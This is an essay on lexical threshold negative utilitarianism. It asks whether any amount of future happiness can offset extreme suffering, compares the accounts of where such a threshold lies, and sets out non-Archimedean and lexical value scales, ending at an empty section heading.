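# Lexical thresholds for extreme suffering and the value of vast futures

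## What it means for suffering to be beyond compensation

Many moral theories hold that enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that suffering can be bad enough to pass a lexical threshold, beyond which no amount of happiness can compensate for it. The best-known position of this kind is lexical threshold negative utilitarianism (LTNU), which holds that some suffering is so bad that no amount of wellbeing enjoyed by other people makes up for it. The dispute matters most when the amount of happiness being weighed against the suffering is very large.

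Suppose a future contains 10^28 excellent lives and one life of unrelieved torture. The torture serves no purpose, but nobody can prevent it without also preventing the excellent lives. Is this future better or worse than no future?

The number is based on estimates in Newberry (2021), *How many lives does the future hold?* If humanity stays on Earth, Newberry expected at least 100 trillion more lives, assuming 11 billion lives a century for a million years. Including scenarios in which people settle other star systems or live as digital minds raised the estimate to about 10^30, or about 10^28 on very pessimistic assumptions about those scenarios. For comparison, about 100 billion people have lived so far. Newberry's figures are probability-weighted averages of the number of lives, and don't measure how well those lives go. The excellence of the lives and the single exception are stipulations.

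A total utilitarian thinks the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, so they give each life a number and add the numbers up. Suppose an excellent life counts as 1 and the tortured life as minus a billion. With 10^28 excellent lives and one tortured life, the sum is 10^28 minus 10^9. The torture cancels only one part in 10^19 of the good, and the future is still enormously better than none. It would be worse than none only if the tortured life were more than 10^28 times as bad as an excellent life is good, and even then, adding enough excellent lives would make it better than none again.

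Someone who accepts LTNU and places this torture past the threshold ranks the same future below no future at all, even with a trillion times as many excellent lives. If two futures each contained one such victim, that person would rank the happier one higher.

A good offsets a bad, in the sense used here, when the two together are at least as good as neither. Philosophers also call this "outweighing" or "compensating". The claim concerns only how the whole future ranks, and the person under torture gets nothing from the happiness of the other 10^28. Vinding (2020), in *On purported positive goods “outweighing” suffering*, complains that utilitarians from Bentham onwards have said little about what this relation is or why anyone should believe in it. Toby Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), cautions that "justifying" suggests a close and deliberate connection between the suffering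 and the benefit. One can deny that any later happiness justifies an atrocity and still think that a history containing the atrocity was good on balance.

Offsetting can happen within one life or between several. A person who accepts a needle to get vaccinated accepts pain for their own benefit. Contestabile (2016), in *Why I'm (Not) a Negative Utilitarian*, thinks a theory that overrides such choices is implausible, but sees no comparable mistake in doubting that one person's happiness can make up for another's misery. The running case involves only offsetting between different people. Choosing a lesser bad over a greater one is different from both kinds of offsetting because happiness plays no part in the comparison, so someone who accepts the threshold can consistently let one person suffer torture to spare two others.

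LTNU belongs to axiology, the theory of which outcomes are better or worse, rather than the theory of what people ought to do. "Lexical" refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. Under LTNU, other considerations likewise matter only when outcomes tie on threshold suffering.

### Four kinds of negative utilitarianism

"Negative utilitarianism" is a loose name for views that give suffering more weight than happiness. Ord sorted them into four by how much more.

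Absolute negative utilitarianism holds that only suffering counts, and that happiness matters only insofar as it reduces suffering. Ord objects by imagining a utopia without suffering that is about to lose nearly all its joy. Its people will keep only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes, an image Ord borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An absolute negative utilitarian who could prevent this loss would have no reason to do so.

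Lexical negative utilitarianism gives happiness some value, but preventing any suffering, however slight, takes priority over it. The view can therefore rank a utopia above a world of muzak and potatoes if the two contain equal suffering. But suppose someone in the utopia pricks a thumb on a rose thorn and finds the smell of the rose well worth it. If reducing everyone to muzak and potatoes were the only way to prevent the prick, the lexical view would require it.

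Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism (LTNU) is the natural way to weaken the view that happiness can never offset suffering. It holds that enough happiness can offset a pinprick and other suffering below a threshold, but that no amount can offset suffering beyond it. Weak negative utilitarianism is weaker still. It gives suffering more weight than happiness, but that weight is always finite, whether it is fixed or varies, so enough happiness could offset any suffering.

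A single choice separates all four. Imagine the same 10^28 people, plus one more, in four possible futures:

- **Potatoes:** nobody suffers, and each life contains a hundredth of the happiness of an excellent one.
- **Contentment:** nobody suffers, and each life contains a tenth.
- **Rose garden:** each life contains half, and one person once pricks a thumb.
- **One tortured:** the running case, with 10^28 excellent lives and one of torture.

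| View | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Absolute | Potatoes and Contentment tie, then Rose garden, then One tortured |
| Lexical | Contentment, Potatoes, Rose garden, One tortured |
| Lexical threshold | Rose garden, Contentment, Potatoes, One tortured |
| Weak, with suffering counting a thousandfold | One tortured, Rose garden, Contentment, Potatoes |

The last row uses the earlier figure of minus a billion for the torture. Weighting suffering a thousand times more heavily makes that minus a trillion, which is still far smaller in size than 10^28. The weight would have to exceed about 5 × 10^18 before Rose garden was the better option. So when the future is large enough, weak negative utilitarians agree with total utilitarians and disagree with everyone else in the table. They disagree with total utilitarians when the amounts of happiness and suffering are closer. For example,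 if suffering counts ten times as much as happiness, accepting 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness makes things worse.

Ord asks what puts units of happiness and suffering on one scale. If the scale measures moral value, a unit of one matters exactly as much as a unit of the other, and the weak view becomes ordinary utilitarianism. If it measures what each contributes to a person's wellbeing, the weak view condemns some trades that leave the person better off and affect nobody else. Contestabile replies that people do trade happiness against suffering, so the two must be comparable. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection about condemning beneficial trades. For LTNU, the corresponding problem arises only for suffering below the threshold, because above it there is no exchange rate to find.

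A person can also spend their whole life fighting suffering without holding any of the four views. A total utilitarian may believe that relieving misery is usually the more efficient way to increase total wellbeing. Ord regards this as perfectly reasonable, and thinks it explains much of what attracts people to the negative theories.

### Three meanings of "veto"

One might say that the tortured life vetoes the other 10^28. That could mean at least three things.

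The *evaluative veto* is the claim that a future containing threshold suffering is worse than no future, however good the rest of it is. The *marginal veto* is the claim that no gain is ever worth adding one more victim. The *veto on action* forbids people to bring about a future containing threshold suffering. The first two are claims about value, but the third is about what people may do, so it needs its own support.

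The two claims about value are easy to confuse, but the marginal veto implies the evaluative veto and not the reverse. Suppose a thousand people will be tortured whatever anyone does, and a policy would add 10^28 excellent lives and one more victim. Under the marginal veto, this addition makes things worse. The evaluative veto alone implies only that the future is worse than nothing with or without the policy, so it doesn't settle whether the addition is bad. To see why the marginal veto implies the evaluative veto, suppose we start with no future and add the victims one at a time, each with any number of happy people. Under the marginal veto, every step makes things worse, so the result is worse than no future.

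In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) defines LTNU in its marginal form, as the claim that adding even one life of a certain tortured kind makes any population worse, whatever good lives are added with it. Anyone who accepts LTNU in this form also accepts the evaluative veto. Mogensen also describes a weaker version, on which only a large enough number of tortured lives is beyond compensation. On that version, the single victim in the running case may not be enough.

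Whether LTNU rules out an action depends on what else one believes. Ord treats every kind of negative utilitarianism as consequentialist, so the right act is the one with the best outcome. On that view, if the future in the running case is worse than none, anyone who can choose between them must choose none. Mogensen's definition of LTNU doesn't include consequentialism. It covers only part of a theory of value and doesn't by itself determine how anyone should act. The word "utilitarianism" in the name is therefore misleading, since one can accept LTNU in this sense without being a utilitarian. There may be strong reasons to preserve humanity that do not rest on the value of adding people to the world. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* makes the related point that one can combine a moral asymmetry between suffering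 and happiness with values that prohibit any attempt to destroy the world.

A person can also accept the veto on action while rejecting both claims about value. Many people find it abhorrent to force innocent people to suffer, even if a utopia could be built no other way. Ord observes that this would still seem abhorrent if the finished utopia contained less suffering overall than the society it replaced. A rule against using people in this way can explain that reaction, but a view about amounts of suffering cannot. So revulsion at a future founded on torture is poor evidence for a lexical threshold until we know which veto it reflects.

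### From Popper to Ord

The modern debate goes back largely to a note in Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Popper denied that suffering and happiness are symmetrical. He argued that suffering makes a direct appeal for help, while there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is already doing well. He also accused utilitarians of assuming a continuous scale on which pain is just negative pleasure, and objected that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", least of all one person's pain by another's pleasure. He recommended aiming for the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness, and sharing unavoidable suffering equally. He conceded that rational argument cannot completely decide the question.

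Read literally, the remark sets no threshold and applies to a pinprick as much as to torture, so it is closer to absolute or lexical negative utilitarianism than to lexical threshold negative utilitarianism (LTNU). Mogensen takes it to mean, literally, that one ought to minimise total suffering. R. N. Smart coined the name "negative utilitarianism" in a short 1958 reply, where he objected that the view's followers would have to welcome the destruction of the world.

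Readers disagree about how literally Popper meant his note on pain and pleasure. According to Ord, Popper answered Smart that minimising suffering was only one of three rules of thumb, meant for public policy and not for individual conduct. The Center for Reducing Suffering objects that the note is separate from the list of three principles, and that Popper introduced the list as the most important principles of a humanitarian ethics. Both sides can appeal to the list, which the quotation site Quotewise reproduces. In it, Popper traces all moral urgency to the urgency of suffering, then offers "Minimize suffering" as one fundamental principle of public policy, "admittedly not the only one". Politically, Popper worried about planners who excuse present misery by pointing to future happiness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts his insistence that the misery of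 one generation is not a mere means to the lasting happiness of later ones. That is closest to a veto on action, whereas the note on pain and pleasure reads more like a claim about value, a distinction Popper never had reason to draw.

The idea that only the worst suffering is beyond compensation has a separate and older history. The Center for Reducing Suffering finds something like it in Edmund Gurney in 1887, and in several writers from 1990 onwards. Jamie Mayerfeld defended the asymmetry between happiness and suffering in a book in the 1990s, and Vinding counts his version among the lexical views.

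Ord, who rejected the view, introduced the name "Lexical Threshold NU" in his 2013 essay. He wrote the essay for friends in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, who had begun to call themselves negative utilitarians. He attributed the view, somewhat tentatively, to the philosopher David Pearce, who had written that no amount of happiness could justify Auschwitz. Ord thought it less bad than the absolute and lexical kinds of negative utilitarianism, and could imagine someone accepting its drawbacks. Mogensen later adopted the name but dropped the consequentialism.

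Ord's definition refers only to "some amount of suffering", which could mean an intensity of pain, a length of time or a number of victims. Pearce's example, which involves a vast number of victims, does not distinguish between these. Mogensen's definition depends on how badly a whole life goes, so a single tortured life is enough, but it leaves open whether a single hour of torture would be.

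## Where the threshold is placed

A lexical threshold could depend on the suffering's intensity, its duration, the badness of the whole life, or whether the sufferer would give up anything for relief. A life of unrelieved torture, like the one in the running case, crosses the threshold on almost any of these criteria. The choice of criterion matters more for suffering that is terrible but brief, or that happens in the middle of a good life. Such suffering is far more common, so the choice largely determines how many possible futures contain suffering that crosses the threshold.

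### Mayerfeld on intensity and duration

Jamie Mayerfeld set out his view in a 1996 article and then at length in *Suffering and Moral Responsibility* (1999). He treats suffering as an affliction of feeling, which depends on how bad a person feels overall at a given moment, whatever they want or think about their life. He regards it as an objective psychological condition that observers can roughly measure and compare between people.

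He holds that the badness of suffering rises faster than its intensity, so a pain twice as intense is more than twice as bad. For example, he judges twelve hours of extreme torture to be worse than a lifetime of bleakness, in which someone has no close companions, diversions or sense of accomplishment, but enough security and stoicism to limit the misery. Seventy years contain about 51,000 periods of twelve hours, so by this judgement the torture is more than 51,000 times as bad as the bleakness, hour for hour. That ratio could still be finite, so the judgement doesn't imply a threshold.

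The threshold comes from a separate claim, that "the bliss of millions cannot justify the lifelong torture of one". This sentence alone leaves open whether the bliss of trillions could. Knutsson (2016), in an introduction to lexical views, takes Mayerfeld to hold later in the book that the lifelong bliss of any number of others cannot counterbalance one person's lifelong torture. So Mayerfeld gives extreme suffering priority over happiness. He also gives it priority over milder suffering. Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, cites the pages that follow for the view that extreme suffering of a certain intensity and duration is worse than any amount of mild suffering. Neither priority implies the other. For example, someone could think that no number of stubbed toes is as bad as a day of torture, and also that enough bliss could make up for that day.

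Knutsson adds that Mayerfeld weighs torture only against bliss in the passage about happiness, so Mayerfeld may allow that some other good could compensate for torture. This is a real possibility, because Mayerfeld doesn't think happiness and suffering are all that matters to wellbeing. LTNU rules out compensation by any kind of wellbeing, so it is a stronger claim than the one Mayerfeld explicitly makes.

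He thinks duration matters as well as intensity, though he gives no exact figure for either. Knutsson distinguishes *strong* lexicality, where any amount of one bad is worse than any amount of another, from *weak* lexicality, where only a large enough amount is. Vinding interprets Mayerfeld's priority over mild suffering in the weak sense. On this reading, a single second of torment might not be worse than every possible amount of toe-stubbing, but some number of seconds would be. One can then require that the seconds belong to one person or form an unbroken stretch, or count them wherever they occur.

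### Asking the sufferer

In *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, Brian Tomasik (2015) lets the person in pain set the threshold. He divides a life into "person-moments", each being the person at one particular time. In his thought experiment, the sufferer has a Stop button and a Continue button, and continuing would bring their later selves something they value. Happiness can offset the suffering if they would press Continue at every moment, but the suffering has passed the threshold if at some moment they would press Stop whatever the reward.

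In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) defends a similar test, which even a brief moment of suffering can meet. The suffering must be unbearable, in the sense that the person cannot consent to it even when trying their hardest, and the person must also believe that no good could outweigh it.

Tomasik thinks there is no impartial point from which to judge whether a large reward is worth being tortured for, and he sides with the person in agony over the same person when calm. He argues that someone who calmly agrees to the trade is a different person-moment from the one who will undergo the torture and regret agreeing. Survivors know more about what the torture was like, but they may forget how bad it was.

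The test can wrongly put a pinprick past the threshold, because someone who is pricked for the benefit of others and gets nothing in return has no selfish reason to agree. Tomasik suggests asking whether the sufferer would accept the present pain if they would later experience all the pleasures and pains in the world. Most people would accept a pinprick for paradise. But he admits that some might not care about paradise, and that it isn't quite coherent to imagine one brain having everyone's experiences, including those of animals. Without something like this addition, though, the test only identifies suffering that a person's own later happiness could offset, which doesn't settle the running case.

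The test can also be reversed. Someone in extreme bliss might accept any amount of later suffering to prolong the bliss, and by the same reasoning no suffering could outweigh it. Tomasik grants that this view is valid but rejects it because it doesn't match his intuitions. Vinding doubts that such pleasures exist or that anyone would endorse the bargain afterwards, whereas some people have, on reflection, endorsed the corresponding judgement about suffering. If the two judgements conflict, he thinks we should sympathise with whoever is worst off. Either way, the asymmetry between suffering and happiness comes from a further moral judgement, not from the act of refusing. Tomasik imagines an agent who would give up any amount of happiness to save one paperclip, but few people would conclude that no amount of happiness could make up for losing a paperclip.

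A refusal in agony might also show only that the person can no longer think about the offer. Tomasik describes a variation, proposed by Elliot Olds, that partly addresses this. Someone has accepted torture in return for a reward. During the torture, they can choose never to have existed, or they can reset their brain to the moment before they agreed, and will then agree again. Resetting brings immediate relief without rejecting the bargain, so a person who chooses it arguably still endorses the trade. Tomasik expects he would choose nonexistence because he wouldn't want the torture to happen again, but he accepts that others might choose differently.

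Infants and most animals cannot consent to anything. If inability to consent were sufficient, even their mildest suffering would pass the threshold. The account therefore needs a substitute for consent, such as how much they would give up to escape the suffering, and someone else has to estimate it.

### A level of pain, or a level of life

The philosopher Justin Klocksiem puts a boundary at an absolute level of intensity, between "discomfort" and "genuine pain". In a passage that Knutsson quotes, Klocksiem counts mosquito bites and hangnails as discomfort, and skinned knees and broken bones as genuine pain. He thinks it would be better to endure discomfort for any length of time than genuine pain for a sufficiently long time.

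This claim compares greater and lesser pains, and by itself it allows happiness to offset either. A lexical threshold in the sense used here also requires that happiness cannot compensate for suffering above the boundary. The critical essay *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* describes such a view, on which extreme suffering is categorically more important than both lesser suffering and pleasure. Such a view can set the threshold higher than the pain of a skinned knee.

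The consent account and a pure intensity account can differ about a constant pain. Vinding (2020) points out in *Clarifying lexical thresholds* that a person may endure such a pain for some time and then find it unbearable. On the consent account, the pain passes the threshold at that point. On a pure intensity account, it was either past the threshold from the beginning or never passes it. Both accounts concern what the person feels, so neither requires a critical temperature at which a burn passes the threshold. An object at 200 degrees Celsius that touches the skin for a split second may cause no suffering, while a rod at 100 degrees causes a great deal if it is held against the skin.

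Mogensen's whole-life definition applies the threshold only to an overall assessment of a person's life, which takes into account everything good and bad that happens to them. Later happiness can therefore lift a life that includes torture above the threshold. How much happiness this takes depends on one's theory of what makes a life go well. If that theory implies that an hour of agony ruins any life, however good the rest, the whole-life account will often agree with the consent account.

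### Three cases

Suppose one person experiences a single second of agony as intense as torture. Another has an hour-long cluster headache, an attack of extremely severe pain centred on one eye. A third spends ten years of childhood under torture and then lives seventy very good years. Whether each person's suffering passes the threshold depends on the account:

| Account | One second of agony | Hour-long cluster headache | Tortured childhood, then a good life |
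|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity and duration | Probably not | Unclear | Probably |
| Consent | Yes, if the person would refuse any reward to continue | Depends on the sufferer | Yes, if any moment was unbearable |
| Intensity alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whole life | No | No, unless it ruins the life | No, if the life is good overall |

The first row is an extrapolation from Mayerfeld, whose firmest judgment about happiness concerns lifelong torture. He also thinks intense happiness would have to last much longer than equally intense suffering to make up for it within one life, which suggests that happiness can sometimes do so. The third row uses a threshold low enough to include cluster headaches, with no minimum duration. Klocksiem's own version requires the pain to last, so a single second might not be enough.

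Cluster headaches show how much the consent account depends on the individual. One patient describes thinking of jumping off a building if the pain didn't stop, but also knowing that the attacks would end and not return for years. That person may be agreeing to continue for the sake of a later self, in which case the suffering falls below the threshold. Someone with the same pain but no such hope might be past the threshold.

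The tortured childhood is most awkward for the whole-life account. If all 10^28 people in a future had ten years of torture followed by seventy years of bliss, and each life was good overall, that future would contain no threshold suffering on this account. Anyone who believes in a threshold because of what torture is like while it is happening will find that hard to accept. The consent account has the opposite difficulty, because the child's perspective takes priority under it even if the victim says at sixty that they are glad to have lived and that the good years were worth it. Tomasik accepts this because he thinks later bliss never benefits the person-moment in agony, but accepting it means disregarding the considered judgement of the only person who has experienced both parts of the life.

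### Very short durations

Every account that applies the threshold to individual moments becomes harder to defend as the agony gets shorter. If no amount of good can compensate for a second of agony, then perhaps none can compensate for a millisecond of it, or a nanosecond. A single nanosecond of agony would then make the future with 10^28 excellent lives worse than no future.

One reply is that agony can't last only a nanosecond. Touching a hot frying pan for a nanosecond probably doesn't feel like a nanosecond in the middle of an hour of contact, because the brain has had no time to produce the suffering. Very short episodes would then fall below the threshold because they aren't intense enough, and the threshold would need no separate rule about duration.

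That reply depends on how brains work, and it doesn't cover a nanosecond of suffering that is stipulated to be just as intense. Nobody has experienced suffering that brief in isolation, so intuitions about it, including the common feeling that it matters less because it is so short, are weak evidence either way. Someone can be confident that a day of torture is beyond compensation and reasonably leave open whether microseconds of it are too.

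A minimum duration would settle the matter but create a new problem. Suppose threshold suffering has to last a full uninterrupted minute. A torturer who paused for one second in every sixty could continue for years without the victim's suffering ever reaching the threshold. Adding up all the time that one person spends in agony would avoid this, and one of the versions that Vinding describes would allow it. But if agony also adds up across people, a large enough future will almost certainly pass the threshold even if nobody suffers for long. For example, if one in a billion of 10^28 people experienced a single microsecond of agony, the total would exceed 300,000 years.

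### What pain research can contribute

Researchers and hospitals already divide pain into levels. The Welfare Footprint Institute estimates how long farmed animals spend in each of four categories of pain: annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. The boundaries depend on how far the pain takes over an animal's attention and behaviour. Excruciating pain is the kind that people would not normally tolerate even for a few seconds.

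The boundary between disabling and excruciating pain is useful for someone who accepts the consent account, because it is close to the point where a sufferer would press Stop, and researchers can look for evidence of it in creatures that cannot describe what they feel. For someone who accepts an intensity account, it is also a less arbitrary place to put the threshold than somewhere between two minor pains, such as a hangnail and a skinned knee.

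Numerical ratings are harder to use because nobody knows whether the steps on a one-to-ten pain scale are equal, or whether one patient's six is the same as another's. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) propose that human feelings vary enormously in intensity. If so, a pain rated ten may be many times worse than one rated nine, and it would be a serious mistake to treat torture as only slightly worse than familiar pain. But their hypothesis covers pleasure as well as pain, and even a pain a million times worse than another is only finitely worse.

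Pain ratings can also miss how a person feels overall, which is what matters on Mayerfeld's view. Vinding, who follows Mayerfeld on this, notes that an experience can contain pain without being bad as a whole. Despair can make an experience terrible without physical pain. Even perfect measurements of these feelings could at most show where people stop tolerating them. Researchers who agreed on every measurement could still disagree about whether other people's happiness can compensate for suffering beyond that point, because that is a moral question.

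### Too high or too low

Every account has to put the threshold at some height, and there are objections to both ends of the range.

Suppose only a life of unrelieved torture crosses the threshold, and a life just short of it counts as minus a billion, where an excellent life counts as one. A future with 10^28 excellent lives could then include 10^18 lives just short of the threshold and still be good, because they would cancel only a tenth of the happiness. That is ten million victims for every human being who has ever lived. Mogensen mentions versions of LTNU with a threshold so extreme that perhaps no life will ever cross it. That makes the view easier to accept, but if no life does cross it, enough happiness could compensate for the suffering in any actual future.

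If a skinned knee meets the threshold when it hurts for long enough, then virtually every future with people in it would contain threshold suffering. The view becomes lexical negative utilitarianism for anything worse than a mosquito bite, and Ord's objection about the rose thorn applies again, with a slightly larger injury.

A defender of the consent account can reply that the sufferer sets the threshold, not the theorist. Tomasik says it falls naturally at the point where a person would switch from choosing to continue to choosing to stop. This makes its placement less arbitrary, but it doesn't remove the objection to a high threshold. A person might be willing to bear great suffering for the sake of their own future, but it doesn't follow that a stranger's happiness can make up for that suffering. A future could still count as good even if a vast number of people in it endured suffering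 they could only just bear, with no benefit to themselves.

There may also be more than one threshold. Vinding (2022), in *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering*, suggests adding a boundary between genuine pain and unbearable suffering to Klocksiem's boundary between discomfort and genuine pain. Each might mark the point where a new kind of bad experience begins, perhaps because a different brain circuit becomes active. Genuine pain could then take priority over any amount of discomfort but still be offset by happiness, and only unbearable suffering would be beyond compensation. This avoids the absurdity about skinned knees without treating a broken bone as equivalent to a large number of mosquito bites. However, happiness could still offset suffering just below the highest boundary.

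Vinding also considers letting lexical priority come in degrees. One state of suffering might be lexically worse than a slightly milder one to a degree of only 0.01, and after a hundred such steps the degree could reach 1. There would then be no exact threshold to defend. But assigning degrees doesn't settle how someone choosing between futures should weigh suffering that is beyond compensation to degree 0.5.

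One could also accept the low threshold. Vinding thinks it is far from clear that we may impose even a pinprick on one person to create happiness for others who are already doing fine, though he finds it more plausible that such an imposition is wrong the worse the suffering is. A low threshold is not much of a problem for a reader who agrees, but such a reader also hardly needs a threshold.

The best answer to the objection about high thresholds is to make suffering extremely hard to outweigh well before it reaches the threshold. Mayerfeld's claim that badness rises faster than intensity suggests this, and a defender can go further and let the happiness needed for compensation grow without limit as suffering approaches the threshold. If it took 10^30 excellent lives to offset one life just below the threshold, a single such life would be enough to make the future in the running case bad.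 A high threshold would then no longer allow that future to count as good despite its 10^18 victims. But a future of 10^28 excellent lives cannot compensate for even one life that takes more than 10^28 to offset, so there is already a threshold in practice at that level of suffering. A defender who sets the official threshold very high still has to say how intense suffering must be to reach this practical one, and the same objections apply if that level is too high or too low.

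## Value scales on which happiness cannot cancel extreme suffering

Someone can add up welfare without accepting that enough happiness can offset any suffering, though many utilitarians conclude otherwise. Their conclusion depends on an assumption about what kind of quantity welfare is. On a total utilitarian's number line, enough excellent lives make up for a life of torture, however low the number assigned to it, so a lexical threshold can look like a mistake in arithmetic wherever its defenders put it.

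Total utilitarianism combines five ideas: an act's consequences determine whether it is right; only welfare matters in those consequences; everyone's welfare matters equally; the value of an outcome is the sum of the welfare in it; and the best outcome has the greatest sum. Someone could accept all five without believing that welfare lies on a single number line, where every bad has an equal and opposite good and enough small goods exceed any large one. Adding that belief implies that happiness can offset any suffering. The belief may be true, but it is a substantive claim about happiness and suffering and needs its own argument.

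### Two numbers instead of one

A simple counterexample shows that the five ideas don't imply offsetting. Describe each world by a pair of numbers, (S, H). S counts the instances of threshold suffering, so it is zero or a positive whole number. H can be any whole number, and gives the balance of everything else, with happiness counting as positive and sub-threshold suffering as negative. To combine two groups of people, add their pairs part by part:

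(S₁, H₁) + (S₂, H₂) = (S₁ + S₂, H₁ + H₂)

A world with lower S is better than one with higher S, whatever their values of H. If two worlds have the same S, the one with the higher H is better.

Suppose an excellent life is (0, 1) and a life of torture is (1, 0). The future in the running case is (1, 10^28), and no future at all is (0, 0), which is better because its S is lower. With a trillion times as many excellent lives, the future becomes (1, 10^40), which is better than (1, 10^28) but still worse than (0, 0). If the extra lives come with a second life of torture, the result is (2, 10^40), which is worse than (1, 10^28). Ordinary trade-offs still work. A month of back pain at (0, −5) and a good summer at (0, 8) add up to (0, 3), which is better than (0, 0).

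This scale treats everyone equally, since swapping two people's welfare leaves both totals unchanged. It also satisfies separability. If a distant planet contributes (3, −7) whatever we do, the running case becomes a choice between (4, 10^28 − 7) and (3, −7), and the world without the extra victim is still better.

Some utilitarians would say that this view isn't utilitarian, because the word is useful for picking out theories on which enough good can offset any bad. Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, uses a similar scale for a different problem about large populations, and thinks there is no good reason to exclude such scales. Lists of numbers can be added just as single numbers can, and more wellbeing is still better. He points out that many readers attribute something similar to John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian who ranked the pleasures of the intellect above those of mere sensation.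 Whether or not the view counts as utilitarian, it shows that one can add up welfare consistently without accepting that happiness can offset torture.

Lexical ordering alone doesn't prevent happiness from offsetting extreme suffering, however. Nebel divides wellbeing into an important part and a trivial part, and the important part can be positive as well as negative. On his scale, a life of torture might be (−10^9, 0) and an excellent life (1, 0). The important parts of 10^28 excellent lives would then easily outweigh the torture, though no amount of trivial pleasure could. The pair model avoids this because S can never be negative, so even the most blissful life cannot reduce it. A defender of the threshold therefore has to explain why the worst suffering belongs in a category of its own and the greatest happiness doesn't, since the arithmetic allows this asymmetry but doesn't justify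 it.

Representing value as a pair of numbers avoids two problems with using a single number and counting torture as minus infinity. First, a future with one victim would be exactly as bad as a future with a thousand, because a thousand times minus infinity is still minus infinity. Second, as Nebel explains, any chance of an infinite good has infinite expected value, so a small chance of it counts for as much as a large one.

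If S is a plain count, an hour of suffering just past the threshold adds as much to it as fifty years of the worst torture. One remedy is to make S depend on the suffering's length and intensity, but then enough hours just past the threshold would be worse than the fifty years. A defender who rejects that conclusion could add a third number for the very worst suffering and compare it before the other two.

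### The Archimedean property

The pair model, unlike the ordinary number line, lacks the Archimedean property. On the number line, for any two positive numbers x and y, however small x is and however large y is, some whole number n makes n times x greater than y. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared wellbeing to milk: a vast heap of bottles with one drop in each can hold more milk than a few full bottles.

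Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, asks what must be true of a quantity before it makes sense to add it up. His standard example is the length of rods laid end to end. There are five conditions:

- **Transitivity:** if one rod is at least as long as another, and that one is at least as long as a third, then the first is at least as long as the third.
- **Completeness:** of any two rods, one is at least as long as the other.
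- **Associativity:** when three rods are joined, it makes no difference which two are joined first.
- **Independence:** joining the same rod to each of two others doesn't change which is longer.
- **The Archimedean condition:** no rod is infinitely longer than another.

If and only if all five hold, we can give every rod a single number so that longer rods get higher numbers and two joined rods get the sum of their separate numbers.

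If we replace rods with worlds and "longer" with "better", the pair model meets every condition except the Archimedean one. That condition requires that if rod a is longer than rod b, then for any rods c and d, enough copies of a joined to c are at least as long as the same number of copies of b joined to d. Let a be one excellent life, (0, 1), let c be one tortured life, (1, 0), and let b and d both be empty, (0, 0). Then n copies of a joined to c give (1, n), while n copies of b joined to d give (0, 0), which is better for every n. Among worlds with the same amount of threshold suffering, the condition holds and H behaves like an ordinary number.

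A scale can lack the Archimedean property and still be mathematically rigorous. *Non-Archimedean extensive measurement with incomparability* (Carlson 2011) develops a theory of additive measurement in which one object can be infinitely greater than another. Nebel doubts that philosophers can take sums of wellbeing for granted even on the usual scale, because every way he considers of making sense of them depends on controversial claims about what is good. Total utilitarians therefore cannot treat the single number line as a neutral starting point. But the same doubt applies to the pair model, which also requires adding one person's welfare to another's.

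### Gambles and the continuity axiom

Defenders of offsetting sometimes appeal to a theorem about preferences between gambles that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. We can also apply it to judgements about which gambles are morally better. If those judgements satisfy four axioms, we can give each outcome a single number so that the better gamble is always the one with the higher expected value, meaning the average of its outcomes' numbers weighted by their probabilities.

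Two of the axioms are completeness and transitivity. The third, independence, requires that mixing two gambles with the same chance of some further outcome doesn't change which is better. The fourth, continuity, requires that, given a best, a middling and a worst outcome, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as getting the middling one for certain.

Someone who accepts a lexical threshold rejects continuity. Suppose the best outcome is 10^28 excellent lives with no torture, the middling one is 10^27 excellent lives with no torture, and the worst is 10^28 excellent lives with one victim. A gamble between the best and worst outcomes, with probability q of the worst, has an expected value of (q, 10^28), while the middling outcome has a value of (0, 10^27). The middling outcome is better for any q above zero, even one in 10^100. When q is zero, the gamble becomes the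 best outcome, which is better than the middling one, so no value of q makes the two equal. A weaker form of continuity would require only that some gamble with q strictly between zero and one be better than the middling outcome, and the pair model violates that too.

Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that even without continuity, the other three axioms are enough for comparing gambles by expected value, except that each value is a list of numbers compared lexically. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) restates his theorem and notes that a list of one number gives the ordinary case. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had themselves briefly considered lexical utility, according to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025).

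Rejecting continuity doesn't make someone vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades, each of which the person accepts as an improvement, that leaves them worse off by their own standards. Someone who ranks gambles by the pair model only accepts trades that lead to a better expected pair, so no series of them can end with a worse one.

Someone who gives extreme suffering lexical priority can still weigh probabilities of such suffering against each other. In *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, Vinding (2022) imagines a choice between helping a billion small beings and a million larger ones. Each small being has a 10 percent chance of being capable of suffering past the threshold, and each larger one has a 51 percent chance. Their lives are equally long, and their worst suffering is equally frequent. The expected number of beings capable of such suffering is 100 million among the small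 beings and 510,000 among the larger ones. Expected value therefore favours helping the small beings, even though each of them probably cannot suffer that badly.

A drawback of this view is that any increase in the chance of threshold suffering, however tiny, outweighs any gain in happiness (H). Since two real options hardly ever carry exactly the same expected amount of threshold suffering, happiness would almost never matter for its own sake in choosing between them. This is a serious objection to what the view recommends, but it doesn't show that the view is incoherent.

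The theorem also gives less support to offsetting than its users suppose. Anyone who cites it against a lexical threshold must assume continuity, which is part of the dispute. Even with continuity, the theorem implies only that each outcome has a number. It doesn't imply that adding excellent lives can raise that number without limit, and on theories that cap the value of happiness, adding them cannot do so.

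### A price that rises without limit

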